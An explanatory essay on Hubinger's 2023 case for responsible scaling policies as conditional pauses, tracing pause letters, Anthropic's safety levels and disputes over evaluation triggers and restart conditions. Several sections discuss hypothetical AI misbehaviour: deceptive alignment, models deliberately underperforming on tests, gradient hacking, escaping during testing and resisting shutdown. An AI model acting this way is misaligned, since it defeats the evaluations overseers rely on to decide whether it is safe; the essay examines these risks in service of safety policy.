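# Evan Hubinger's "RSPs are pauses done right" and the argument for conditional pauses

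## Calls for a pause and the first responsible scaling policies, March to October 2023

*RSPs are pauses done right* is an essay on AI policy that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published on 14 October 2023. An RSP, or responsible scaling policy, is a developer's published statement of which AI capabilities it can handle safely and when it would have to stop until its protections improve. Scaling means making AI models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. Hubinger argued that people who wanted a pause in AI development should campaign for companies to adopt such policies and for laws to require them. Two disputes followed, over whether tests can determine when a developer must stop and when it may resume, and over whether voluntary promises bind companies and lead to legislation. Both were still going on at the end of 2026.

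Hubinger joined an argument that was already seven months old. Most people in it agreed that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, but they disagreed about what should start and end a pause. An unconditional pause begins at once or on a set date, regardless of how current models perform in tests. A conditional pause begins when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability and ends when stated protections are in place. The trigger is the test result that starts a conditional pause, and the restart condition is what the developer must show before continuing.

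### The six-month letter

The best-known call for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Work on less powerful systems could continue. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

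That phrase is the closest thing in the letter to a condition for restarting. The institute did not say what measurement would show that a system had met this standard, who would judge the result, or what should happen if the protocols did not exist after six months. The words "at least" leave room for a longer pause, but a reader could just as easily take the letter as a request for a six-month one.

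Nine days later, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained how a pause would start more clearly than how it would end. It proposed using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy for the resulting model's power, so that a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. The institute's staff hoped that competing companies would stop and coordinate. They also conceded that the government measures on their list, including new regulators and the tracking of large computing clusters, would take longer than the six-month pause.

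The six months passed and nobody had paused. By then more than 30,000 people had signed the letter. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute pointed to developments since the letter: a tougher draft AI law in the European Union, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

### The case for a conditional pause

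In the same month the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, held a debate on whether to campaign for a pause. The blogger Scott Alexander summed it up in *Pause For Thought* (2023). The organisers could not find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

Alexander's first reason was that labs probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. His second was that chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could then make one large jump instead of several small steps. Researchers call this a compute overhang, and they worry about it because small steps give people a chance to find and fix problems in weaker systems. His third was that careful developers are the most likely to obey a pause, and the others would catch up.

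"Aim for conditional pauses", posted on 25 September, proposed a later pause to avoid these objections. The forum's index, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, lists the writer only as AnonResearcherMajorAILab. The researcher compared five courses of action, assuming for the sake of argument that each could succeed.

The researcher tentatively ranked a permanent worldwide halt first, but dropped it because almost everyone agreed it was unrealistic. The halt would rule out new frontier models, new architectures, better training algorithms and improved chips, perhaps while allowing one closely monitored government project to build safe AI. The researcher reasoned that a world able to coordinate that well could probably handle its other problems too, and that human ingenuity could eventually supply many of AI's benefits.

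The conditional pause came out best among the remaining options. Regulators would require a developer to stop improving its models' capabilities once a model crossed a risk threshold on fairly standard tests, with some room for error. One example of a threshold was a model completing, with 80% reliability, 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help. The developer could resume after producing enough evidence that the risk would not arise.

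The researcher ranked iterative deployment and an unconditional temporary pause lower, was unsure how to order the two, and put racing ahead at full speed last. Under iterative deployment, companies release systems, watch for harm, fix what they find and withdraw a system if necessary. The unconditional pause would ban models above a computing limit, and regulators would have to keep lowering that limit as the resources needed to build a catastrophic model shrank (by a factor of about three each year, in the researcher's scenario).

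The main reason to wait for a trigger rather than stop today was research. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a later pause would give them better material to work on. It might even last longer, because political will should grow as the evidence of danger becomes clearer, though the researcher was very uncertain about this. Society would also get practice in handling misuse of real systems. The remaining reasons were political. Most people can accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system, and a rule about future models does not require anyone to give up what they are doing now.

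The researcher granted that an unconditional pause has some advantages. It is easier to explain, which matters a lot in public campaigns, where a message can be only about five words long. It is also simpler to implement, but governments enforce far more complicated rules. Companies would find it harder to game, which might matter a good deal in the long run. It also carries less risk of missing the moment when systems become dangerous, but the researcher replied that a conditional pause can have a low trigger, such as ten passes on the dozen or so tasks that ARC Evals then used to test for autonomous replication.

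A commenter on the post agreed that pausing at the last safe moment makes sense, but asked why anyone should assume that moment had not already come. The researcher answered that a conditional pause fails if a model escapes during training or testing, or if it deliberately does badly on the tests, and thought the chance of either was negligible before a model could pass ten of the tasks. The commenter was less sure, partly because better algorithms elsewhere might soon bring other developers to the same threshold. The two were now disagreeing about how large a safety margin to leave. An unconditional pause is in effect a conditional one with the largest possible margin, and the margin one wants depends on how suddenly one expects capabilities to arrive.

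The researcher also said, cautioning that it was hearsay, that good regulation often starts as something private companies already do. Hubinger's plan would rely heavily on that idea.

### What ARC Evals meant by an RSP

ARC Evals, an evaluation group now called METR, had been consulting with several parties on how to write down the conditions for a pause. On 26 September 2023 it set out the concept of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) in *Responsible Scaling Policies*. It defined an RSP as specifying the level of capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

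The group wanted a good policy to cover five things: the capabilities that mark the limit, the protections needed to contain them, the procedure for testing, the response when a model passes the limit, and a way for outsiders to check that the developer follows the policy. The developer's response had to include being ready to pause.

ARC Evals gave the example of a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the biology of making a bioweapon. The developer would need to stop users from getting that help and prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. It must not deploy the model, even internally, unless it can reliably restrict use. If its security is too weak to prevent theft, it must protect the weights as best it can and build no more models with such abilities. For more extreme capabilities, such as the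 potential to cause human extinction, ARC Evals thought an RSP might commit a developer to pause indefinitely.

ARC Evals first presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it too early to worry. Some readers worried that the group would seem to be offering RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. ARC Evals revised the page on 26 October, and the present version, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, warns that voluntary commitments will not be enough to contain the risks and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation. The group also softened its September claim that adopting an RSP "should be" a strong signal that a developer will notice danger and react, writing instead that it "should ideally be" a strong signal of how likely the developer is to do so. Both changes came twelve days after Hubinger's essay, so he was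 defending RSPs as ARC Evals had first described them.

METR also allows a company, in some scenarios, to keep scaling because its rivals are doing so, provided it has exhausted other means, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) had already adopted version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals. It has since rewritten the policy. The original version covered catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered scale that matches levels of model capability to required protections. Anthropic modelled the scale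 loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

| Level | Models it covers | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that are not yet of practical use; Anthropic put its own Claude 2 here | Security against opportunistic attackers, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
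| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show low-level autonomy | Security that makes theft of the weights unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; no release until expert testers fail to extract dangerous help |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay the release of new models, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level on the scale. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

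Anthropic would test its models for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch gains from better fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company estimated it from measured performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If engineers halve the computation needed for a given result, a run with twice the computation counts as a fourfold increase.

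Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger early, when a model would still need a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the level Anthropic feared. A model that just misses the trigger at one test can grow at most fourfold before the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare while staff run that test. The arithmetic is sound if the buffer really is sixfold, but Anthropic could only aim for that figure because, as it admitted, nobody could yet put a firm upper bound on what a model can do.

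Anthropic defined the trigger for autonomy fairly exactly. It would give a model tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple self-spreading program on a test network. One success in ten tries counted as a pass, and passing half the tasks set off the trigger. Anthropic had no such numerical threshold for misuse yet. It was still working out with biosecurity experts which capabilities should count, and expected disagreement at every step.

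If a model set off a trigger and the next level's security measures were ready, training could continue once staff switched them on. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company defined that level and put its security measures in place. If it had already passed the level, staff would lock down the weights at once and consider deleting them. The company could also conclude that its test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue.

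This is a real restart condition, which the open letter of March lacked. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it had met the condition, and could revise the condition with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

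The largest gap in the policy was ASL-4, whose capabilities and warning signs Anthropic promised to define before first training an ASL-3 model. In the meantime, it guessed that an ASL-4 model might be able to replicate in the real world and resist shutdown, or greatly help a malicious AI project. The company did not know what protections would suffice, but thought it might need an "affirmative case" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe of its own accord. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in its announcement of the policy that this might require solving open research problems, such as how to predict a model's likely behaviour from its internal workings.

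### Two kinds of evaluation

The step from ASL-3 to ASL-4 also changes the kind of test used. Hubinger had distinguished the two kinds by the end of July 2023, in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it were trying to, such as copy itself to other computers and keep running. An alignment evaluation, which he was calling a safety evaluation by October, tests under what circumstances a model would actually try. His example was whether a model would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

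Hubinger sketched how capability and safety evaluations might fit together, without claiming that the scheme was good. A developer first uses capability evaluations to forecast whether its next model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. If the model could not, the developer may train it. If it might be able to, the developer trains it only if safety evaluations give confidence that it will not try. Otherwise, the developer does not train any larger models.

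Anthropic's autonomy tests for ASL-3 belong to the first step. The company planned to train the model to be as helpful as possible before testing, so that testers would not mistake a refusal for inability. The affirmative case it imagined for ASL-4 belongs to the second step. The argument in Hubinger's October essay depends on how far anyone can trust either kind of test.

Hubinger had a personal stake in the argument, which he disclosed in the first lines of *RSPs are pauses done right*. He was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft the company's RSP. His research there was on "model organisms of misalignment", models that researchers deliberately give bad tendencies in order to study them. Before joining Anthropic, he spent three years as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about controlling advanced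 AI. Anthropic was then the only company with an RSP, so when Hubinger asked other developers to adopt one, he was asking them to follow his employer.

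## Hubinger's argument of October 2023

Hubinger wrote *RSPs are pauses done right* for people who already wanted a pause, and he centred his argument on how that pause would end. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, which he calls a resumption condition, and should campaign to have it written into RSPs. People with no such condition want a permanent stop. Hubinger sympathised with them but thought a stop was not yet realistic. Even if it were, he thought the best way to get one would be through RSPs with thresholds that are practically impossible to meet.

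As premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who want a pause either have a restart condition in mind or want AI development to stop for good.
2. An RSP can contain any restart condition, including one that no developer could satisfy.
3. Companies and governments are more likely to adopt RSPs than to agree to a pause with no stated trigger or end.
4. So people who want a pause or a stop should campaign for RSPs with strong conditions, and for laws that require them.

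The claim that an RSP can contain any condition is nearly true by definition, and most of the essay defends the claim about what companies and governments will accept. But several commenters objected to the starting point. Greg Colbourn, who wanted an immediate halt, wrote that companies should simply stop building bigger AIs and that people could decide later whether, when and how to restart. Another commenter's condition was that scientists should have a much clearer idea of how to build very capable AI without a large risk of extinction. The commenter said that nobody could turn this into a benchmark yet, so a pause had to stay vague.

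In a comment on the day of publication, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that the pause in the institute's letter should last until someone affirmatively demonstrates that the risk is gone. He said that developers should have to show this to outside organisations, and that there should be no presumption that the pause will be temporary. Like Hubinger, Aguirre wants a condition for restarting, but an RSP lets developers continue until a test detects danger, whereas his pause would stop them until someone has shown that continuing is safe. For models capable of taking control from humans, Hubinger's plan would also stop developers until safety has been shown.

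### A story of how things go well

Hubinger made the argument as part of a five-step story of how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe. He called the story one possible route to success and said he did not expect it to happen by default.

Hubinger's plan begins with AI companies adopting RSPs that set the safety, alignment or security targets they must meet before resuming after a pause. At this stage, the companies rely almost entirely on capability evaluations, as in the first step of the scheme he had sketched in July. Safety evaluations mostly concern theft and misuse. Every company also states in its RSP that nobody yet knows what measurement could show that a model capable of takeover is safe.

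Governments then notice the companies' system and turn it into hard regulation. Meanwhile, researchers work out how to do understanding-based evaluations, which check whether developers understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden dangerous aims. They finish before regulators need to specify which tests a model capable of takeover must pass, and governments then make these evaluations mandatory for such models.

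In the last step, developers begin to reach that level of capability. Some may pass because they have made enough progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. The rest stay blocked until they pass, which forces them to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

Researchers therefore need to develop a valid test of understanding, and developers then need enough understanding to pass it. The scenario can still work if nobody passes for a long time, but the test itself has to be ready on time. Even a late test could be acceptable if regulators treat a missing test as a failed one. Late legislation is a worse problem, because until a law is enacted, only the companies' own promises stop them from starting the next training run.

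One commenter worried that RSPs assume both that scaling before the first trigger carries a trivial risk of extinction and that there will be a substantial period in which models set off triggers but are still safe. Hubinger mostly accepted the first assumption. He would be very surprised if the next generation of models posed a substantial risk of extinction, and if it did, he thought the world had mostly lost already, because no adequate regulation was close to ready. He thought the second assumption required only that capabilities grow somewhat continuously, provided that developers kept testing during training and limited the size of each jump. The commenter shared his intuition about the next models but would not rely on it. The commenter wrote that nobody's intuitions were good enough to put the risk below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power, and that a 1% risk of killing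 everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

### Why Hubinger left the last test blank

Hubinger asked companies to leave "an explicitly empty hole" in their RSPs where the safety test for models capable of takeover should go. This request follows from his earlier work on what makes a test trustworthy.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger argued that testers can often detect a capability by training the model on the task they want to measure. To find out whether a model could learn how to develop biological weapons, they could write multiple-choice questions, train the model on a random portion and test it on the rest. If the model tries to hide its ability by answering wrongly, training pushes it towards the right answers. It could resist only by manipulating how training changes it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Hubinger thought this would probably be too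 difficult for models until they were well beyond human ability. Training by trial and error gives testers less protection, since a model can avoid attempting the behaviour they would reward. In the October essay he concluded that, with such training and careful engineering, developers can carry out capability evaluations "reliably and robustly", a claim that critics soon disputed.

This method does not work for safety evaluations, because training a model to do something hides whether it would have done it anyway. But without this training, a model that recognises the test can give the answers testers want. Hubinger was especially worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model with unintended aims behaves well during training and testing, and so scores very well, because doing so serves those aims.

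Hubinger's proposed solution, in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023), was to test the developer's understanding of a model as well as the model's behaviour. The developer would have to explain what sort of model its training had produced and why, and more capable models would require more understanding. Hubinger wanted a standard that did not tie developers to a particular technique, so mechanistic interpretability would be only one way to meet it. He also wanted the standard to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model that well.

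He went through the existing candidates and found a problem with each:

- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by altering the parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. A developer could pass by declaring every part relevant, which explains nothing.
- In auditing games, investigators use interpretability tools to tell models apart and find how they differ. The games measure how good the tools are, and a developer with good tools may still not understand its own model.
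- Examiners could ask a developer to predict how its model will behave in new situations. But the developer could train a similar model and watch what it does, without understanding either of them.

Hubinger thought a bad test could do more harm than admitting that no good test existed. Once passing it counts as proof of safety, companies have little reason to look for deception that it cannot detect. He told commenters in October that any test of understanding written then would probably be too easy to game.

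However, the gap is useful only if everyone reads it as a prohibition. In Hubinger's story they do, since a developer that cannot demonstrate its understanding may not scale. But a company could also publish a policy with a gap and later fill it with whatever test it could pass. Hubinger saw this danger and said he wanted public scrutiny of RSPs partly to prevent it.

### The reasons for choosing RSPs

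Hubinger's first complaint about pause campaigners was that they were not asking for any particular policy. Companies and governments did not know how to respond, he wrote, because nobody liked or advocated the six-month pause. An RSP gives them something definite to adopt. This argument assumes that vagueness holds decision-makers back, but they might understand a demand to stop and not want to. Hubinger also overstated the contrast. RSPs are much more definite about when a pause starts, but for the most dangerous models he did not have a finished restart condition either. He explained well why nobody could write one yet, but the commenter who defended a vague pause had given the same explanation.

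He also expected early RSPs, despite their gaps, to make later victories easier. His 2022 post *AI coordination needs clear wins* argued that people gain influence by using it successfully. He cited research on US presidents, whose legislative successes tend to lead to more successes instead of using up their influence. Hubinger thought AI safety advocates had won few big victories in getting the leading labs to cooperate, and should start with small ones. He also warned that failed attempts have the opposite effect, a caveat he did not repeat in October. The argument therefore assumes that what holds for presidents also holds for AI campaigners, and that people will continue to see the first RSPs as successes. Under the same theory, campaigners would lose influence if companies later weakened those RSPs.

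Hubinger also argued that voluntary commitments have historically been one of the best ways to shape regulation. He wrote that governments are very good at dealing with cases where "80% of the players have committed to safety standards" and the other 20% are charging ahead recklessly, because they can simply make the rest comply. He gave no historical examples, and only one company had an RSP at the time, though he had heard positive signals from others. The argument also assumes that the standards of the 80% are good enough to impose on everybody. He had seen more progress from approaching companies first, but saw no reason not to approach governments in parallel.

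Another attraction was that an RSP takes effect only when a model has capabilities connected to a recognisable harm. Its supporters can therefore explain exactly what they are trying to prevent, which Hubinger thought would make the proposal look more serious. It might also reduce opposition from people who publish their models openly, because they could continue to do so below a certain level of capability, although he wanted a lower threshold for them because open models are easier to misuse. People who doubt that language models will ever become generally intelligent also have little reason to object, because if they are right, the models will never reach the thresholds that trigger restrictions.

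Hubinger did not think it mattered much which dangerous capabilities developers tested. He expected most of them to be highly correlated, so that a model that is good at one will probably be good at the others, and developers could mostly test whichever ones policymakers find most convincing. He proposed checking the correlation and changing course if it turned out to be weak. One commenter pointed out that the policy itself might weaken the correlation, since companies trying to stay under a threshold would suppress the specific abilities the tests measure.

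The last of the political reasons resembles one that the anonymous researcher had given in September, that companies and governments give up future value more readily than present value. This probably does make them more willing to sign a commitment. But by the time a model triggers a pause, the future value has become present value, and the company has the same reason to resist that Hubinger said it has today. That is presumably why he wanted laws in place by then.

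### What Hubinger asked campaigners to press for

Hubinger worried that the plan could fail at any step, and thought public pressure could help at each one. He asked campaigners to press for the following:

- As many AI companies as possible should publish RSPs.
- For models too weak to take over, the companies should commit to capability evaluations that include training the model on the task.
- They should provide evidence that they will test effectively and that models will not get away with deliberately doing badly, for example by committing to use an external auditor.
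- For models that might be able to take over, they should leave the safety test explicitly blank until researchers know how to evaluate understanding.
- Governments should make RSPs mandatory for all AI companies, with the same features and ideally with stronger conditions.
- Once solid understanding-based evaluations exist, governments should make those mandatory as well.

He was especially worried about the last of these, but he did not think people would be hard to persuade, because most find it reasonable that a company should understand what its AI is doing.

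### An illustration

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer detects a dangerous capability at time C, and the protections it needs are ready at time S. If the developer follows its policy, the pause lasts

max(0, S − C).

In this example, the developer detects the danger in month 12. The table compares its conditional pause with a fixed six-month pause that starts in the same month.

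| Protections | Conditional pause | Fixed six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ready in month 10, two months early | None | Lasts six months although the protections are already in place |
| Ready in month 21, nine months late | Nine months | Ends three months before the protections are ready |
| Never ready, because no valid safety test exists | No end | Ends after six months with no evidence of safety |

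The same policy can therefore produce no pause, if the developer prepares early as an RSP encourages, or a pause that never ends, if the developer is blocked in the way Hubinger describes. The second outcome also shows how someone who wants a permanent stop could get one through an RSP.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Future of Life Institute, which wanted an immediate pause of at least six months. If developers had stopped for six months from month 0 while work on protections continued at full speed, the dangerous capability would appear in month 18 instead of month 12. Protections would still be due in month 21, so the gap would shrink from nine months to three, and an RSP could cover it. An early pause and an RSP can therefore work together. The pause would help less if work on protections also slowed because researchers had only weaker models to study.

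C and S are not independent in Hubinger's plan either. He expected a blocked developer to put more resources into interpretability, which should bring S forward. The formula also holds only if the developer detects the danger in time and the protections it calls ready are in fact ready.

### What the title claims

Some readers took the title to mean that people campaigning for other kinds of pause were doing it wrong. Hubinger spent much of the discussion under the essay explaining that he favoured pausing or stopping AI development and that RSPs were the most effective way he knew to do it. He denied believing that RSPs are all anyone needs, or that pauses or campaigns for them are bad. When a critic said it would help if RSP supporters also endorsed a moratorium, a global cap on computing power or a licensing regime, Hubinger said he definitely agreed. But he told another commenter that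 energy spent on protests and letters to Congress for a pause would be better spent campaigning for good RSPs.

One reader objected that "done right" suggests RSPs will work, when even the most effective known option might not. Hubinger answered that his title plainly meant that RSPs are the right way to do pauses, as far as he knew. His essay better supports the more modest reading, since the path it describes to a good outcome depends on solving an open scientific problem, and he told commenters he was not predicting that anyone would solve it.

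Hubinger also said that he was giving his own views on RSPs in general and not speaking for Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had presented its policy differently on a podcast eight days earlier. Amodei rejected both building as fast as possible and pausing outright, and said of the latter that it "doesn't make much sense to me either". He liked that the policy slows the company down only where there is a critical danger. Both men could be describing the same rule, with Amodei emphasising how much scaling it allows and Hubinger the point at which it would make a developer stop.

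At the start of 2025 a reader proposed correcting the essay's title. The reader argued that voluntary RSPs are not pauses done right, but that RSPs imposed through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that he had stressed regulation about as strongly as possible, since government action was the second step of his story. The reader agreed that the essay gave regulation a lot of weight, but still thought the title implied something not quite right.

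## Whether tests can say when to stop and when to resume

In October 2023 Hubinger was confident that tests could trigger a pause in time. He was also clear that nobody had a test that could show when it was safe to end one for a model capable of taking over. Critics thought he was too confident in the tests for pausing, and some doubted that companies should leave the conditions for resuming undefined until researchers could specify them.

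### Objections to the trigger

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, strongly disagreed with Hubinger's claim that developers can evaluate capabilities "reliably and robustly". In a November 2023 comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*, he wrote that new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities arrive often and unpredictably, and gave the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He also argued that a language model can do much more once people connect it to tools and let it write code. A developer has some advantages over outsiders, since it can train the model further and inspect its internals, but Krueger doubted that these would be enough against "the entire world's ingenuity". He thought it would take years of research just to find out how far Hubinger's claim was true.

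Hubinger conceded that his original statement was probably too strong, and that testers should certainly use the best scaffolding they have, meaning the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in many steps. But he thought the problem was not that bad, because scaffolding at the time did not generally improve performance much compared with scaling, and chain of thought was "just not that helpful on most tasks". He added that developers could also test directly for abilities that would make scaffolding more effective, such as a model's ability to correct its own errors.

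Hubinger's main counterpoint was that the problem mostly arises when a developer releases a model widely. A developer that keeps its largest model in-house for alignment research, or shares it with a few partners, can test the scaffolding that people will use. He suggested that once a model passes a threshold for self-correction, RSPs should allow its deployment only where the developer can test the scaffolding in advance. This would deal with much of Krueger's objection, but it would keep a company's best model away from most of its customers.

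In a related comment on the forum LessWrong, Joe Collman argued that an RSP takes effect only when developers detect a capability and also realise that it matters for some risk, and that they can fail at either. Hubinger replied that capability evaluation was mostly solved in theory and needed only good implementation. Collman thought this was true only of the methods then available. To rule out misuse, testers need methods as good as any that people will invent later. If the danger is the model itself, testers rely on assumptions, such as that it cannot manipulate its own training. Collman guessed that people would be surprised the first time one of these assumptions failed.

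Another reader found the same weakness in Anthropic's definition of ASL-3, which covered models that could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after further training costing less than 1% of the original training. The reader accepted that a limit makes testing manageable, but did not think 1% was conservative if someone might steal the weights, since a thief could spend more or wait a few years for better methods.

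Hubinger had also said that it hardly mattered which dangerous capabilities developers tested, because most of them should rise together. The commenter who expected companies to suppress the tested abilities argued that even companies trying to suppress dangerous abilities in general would check their success mainly on the abilities in the RSP, so those would fall the most. If a developer leaves all virology out of its training data, for example, a test will correctly find that the model is worse at virology, but the result will no longer be much of a guide to how well the model can hack. Hubinger's proposal to check the correlation would catch the problem only if developers kept testing the other abilities too, which gives up the convenience of testing a few.

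Even a test that works is useful only if models trigger it before they are dangerous. A commenter posting as "jaan", apparently Future of Life Institute co-founder Jaan Tallinn, doubted that they would and warned of 80 million expected deaths. *All of jaan's Comments + Replies* collects the exchange. The argument does not depend on the commenter's figure of 1%, since even 0.1% would mean eight million expected deaths, possibly before any model had reached a trigger. One can still dispute whether doubt about everyone's intuitions should be counted as if it were a measured risk.

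Hubinger answered that developers can set a trigger at any level, so there should be some level at which a model is still safe but a more capable one would not be. The difficulty is finding that level in advance. He admitted that because capabilities are correlated, many early warning signs should appear together, but so might the dangerous capabilities. He thought the scheme could work with only "marginally continuous" progress if tests are frequent and jumps are limited. An extremely abrupt jump could defeat it, but he thought such a jump was pretty unlikely.

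The commenter agreed that the conditions for ending a pause, once worked out, might well resemble an RSP, but wanted a moratorium on scaling until internationally acceptable RSPs were in place. The commenter and Hubinger disagreed more about whether companies should keep scaling while people wrote the policy than about what a good policy would contain.

### Objections to the blank restart condition

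One critic gave an example of a proper commitment, in which a developer stops scaling if a model scores above 20 on an imaginary "Hubinger Deception Screener" and doesn't resume until the model scores below 10 on another, more conservative test. Collman mostly agreed, but thought such tests would not be enough because they cover only problems somebody has thought of. He also wanted strong evidence that there were no catastrophic problems nobody had thought of. Hubinger said this was why he favoured understanding-based evaluations, because a developer that really understood its model would know if something was wrong, even if every other test had missed it.

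Collman then asked why RSPs should not require such an evaluation immediately. Hubinger wanted governments to mandate understanding-based evaluations once solid ones existed, but Collman wanted the requirement in force before it was needed, whether or not anyone had a test by then. He suggested that an RSP could describe what the test must achieve and who must approve it, for example at least two of three named researchers, one of them Krueger. Hubinger repeated his fear that companies would game an early test, and pointed out that researchers first need to know how to judge whether someone understands a model, which is a different problem from understanding it.

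These positions are closer than they look. Collman wanted the policy to settle in advance who would decide that a test was good enough, not to have the test itself written early. Hubinger's blank leaves that open, and a company under pressure to resume would want to decide it for itself. Collman's other suggestions in the comments on *RSPs are pauses done right* had the same purpose. Where nobody could write a precise condition, he wanted companies to adopt an "unreasonably conservative" default and relax it only after outsiders had reviewed a compelling argument. He also wanted them to state openly that a pause might last for years.

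Another commenter worried that if concrete conditions were demanded too early, researchers would turn to whatever they could already measure, and the growing number of metrics would make people think the field understood more than it did. The commenter had seen this happen in neuroscience, where researchers measure reaction times and electrical activity in the brain and call the relationship between them attention, without knowing what attention is. Hubinger replied that this was consistent with his proposal to use tests where developers could trust them and to be explicit about where they could not. He also thought it unfair to criticise his story of success for assuming a solution to an unsolved problem, since every such story has to do that.

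Aguirre objected that a company left to judge whether its own model is safe will be reluctant to pause and eager to resume, because it is under the same competitive pressure that drives scaling. He therefore wanted developers to convince outsiders first, though he accepted that this might be impossible. Hubinger did not reply to him on the EA Forum. Hubinger's plan eventually hands the decision to governments, but in the early stages companies test their own models, ideally with an external auditor.

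### Later evidence on triggers

Hubinger's remark about chain of thought has not held up well. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and other developers soon released their own reasoning models, which were trained to work through problems at length before answering. These models were far better at mathematics and programming than earlier ones. But Hubinger had written "at least currently", and he was discussing techniques for use on a finished model, whereas reasoning models get additional training. A developer that does this training can test the model again afterwards, and Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months partly to catch such gains. However, a test of the original model would not have shown what someone with its weights could train it to do a year later. Krueger's objection is therefore strongest for models whose weights are published or stolen.

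The evidence is more favorable to Hubinger on fine-tuning, the further training that he wanted testers to use. *The Elicitation Game* compares ways of bringing out abilities that its researchers had deliberately hidden in models. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. Combining techniques also helped, but the researchers recommended fine-tuning wherever possible. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can defeat some kinds of concealment, but weaker evidence that testers will find what they need to, because these researchers knew what they had hidden.

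Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 protections, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, showed that a trigger could work without a clear test result. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the step was "precautionary and provisional", because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold, but acted because it could no longer be sure that the model was under it.

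This counts in favour of RSPs, and it puts the burden of proof roughly where Aguirre wanted it. But this was the easy case, because the protections were ready and Anthropic could release the model with them. An ambiguous result would cost a company much more if the protections were years away, and the decision on Claude Opus 4 is weak evidence of what a company would do then.

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 against its two ASL-4 thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research and development. Hubinger wrote that the company had specified both clearly and that the model was below them. In 2023, Collman had wanted safety levels defined immediately because he feared that companies would otherwise choose definitions that let them keep scaling. Anthropic did define the thresholds, but the reader who objected to Hubinger's title at the start of 2025 had also complained that the company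 still had no ASL-4 requirements, meaning the protections that such a model would need. Companies evidently find it easier to define dangerous capabilities than adequate protections.

Even when a trigger is written down, experts can be unsure whether a model has met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 might be dangerous because of how much AI research they could do. After seeing extensive private data, METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explained that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations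 were very uncertain, which made the judgement much less clear-cut than the pass marks in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

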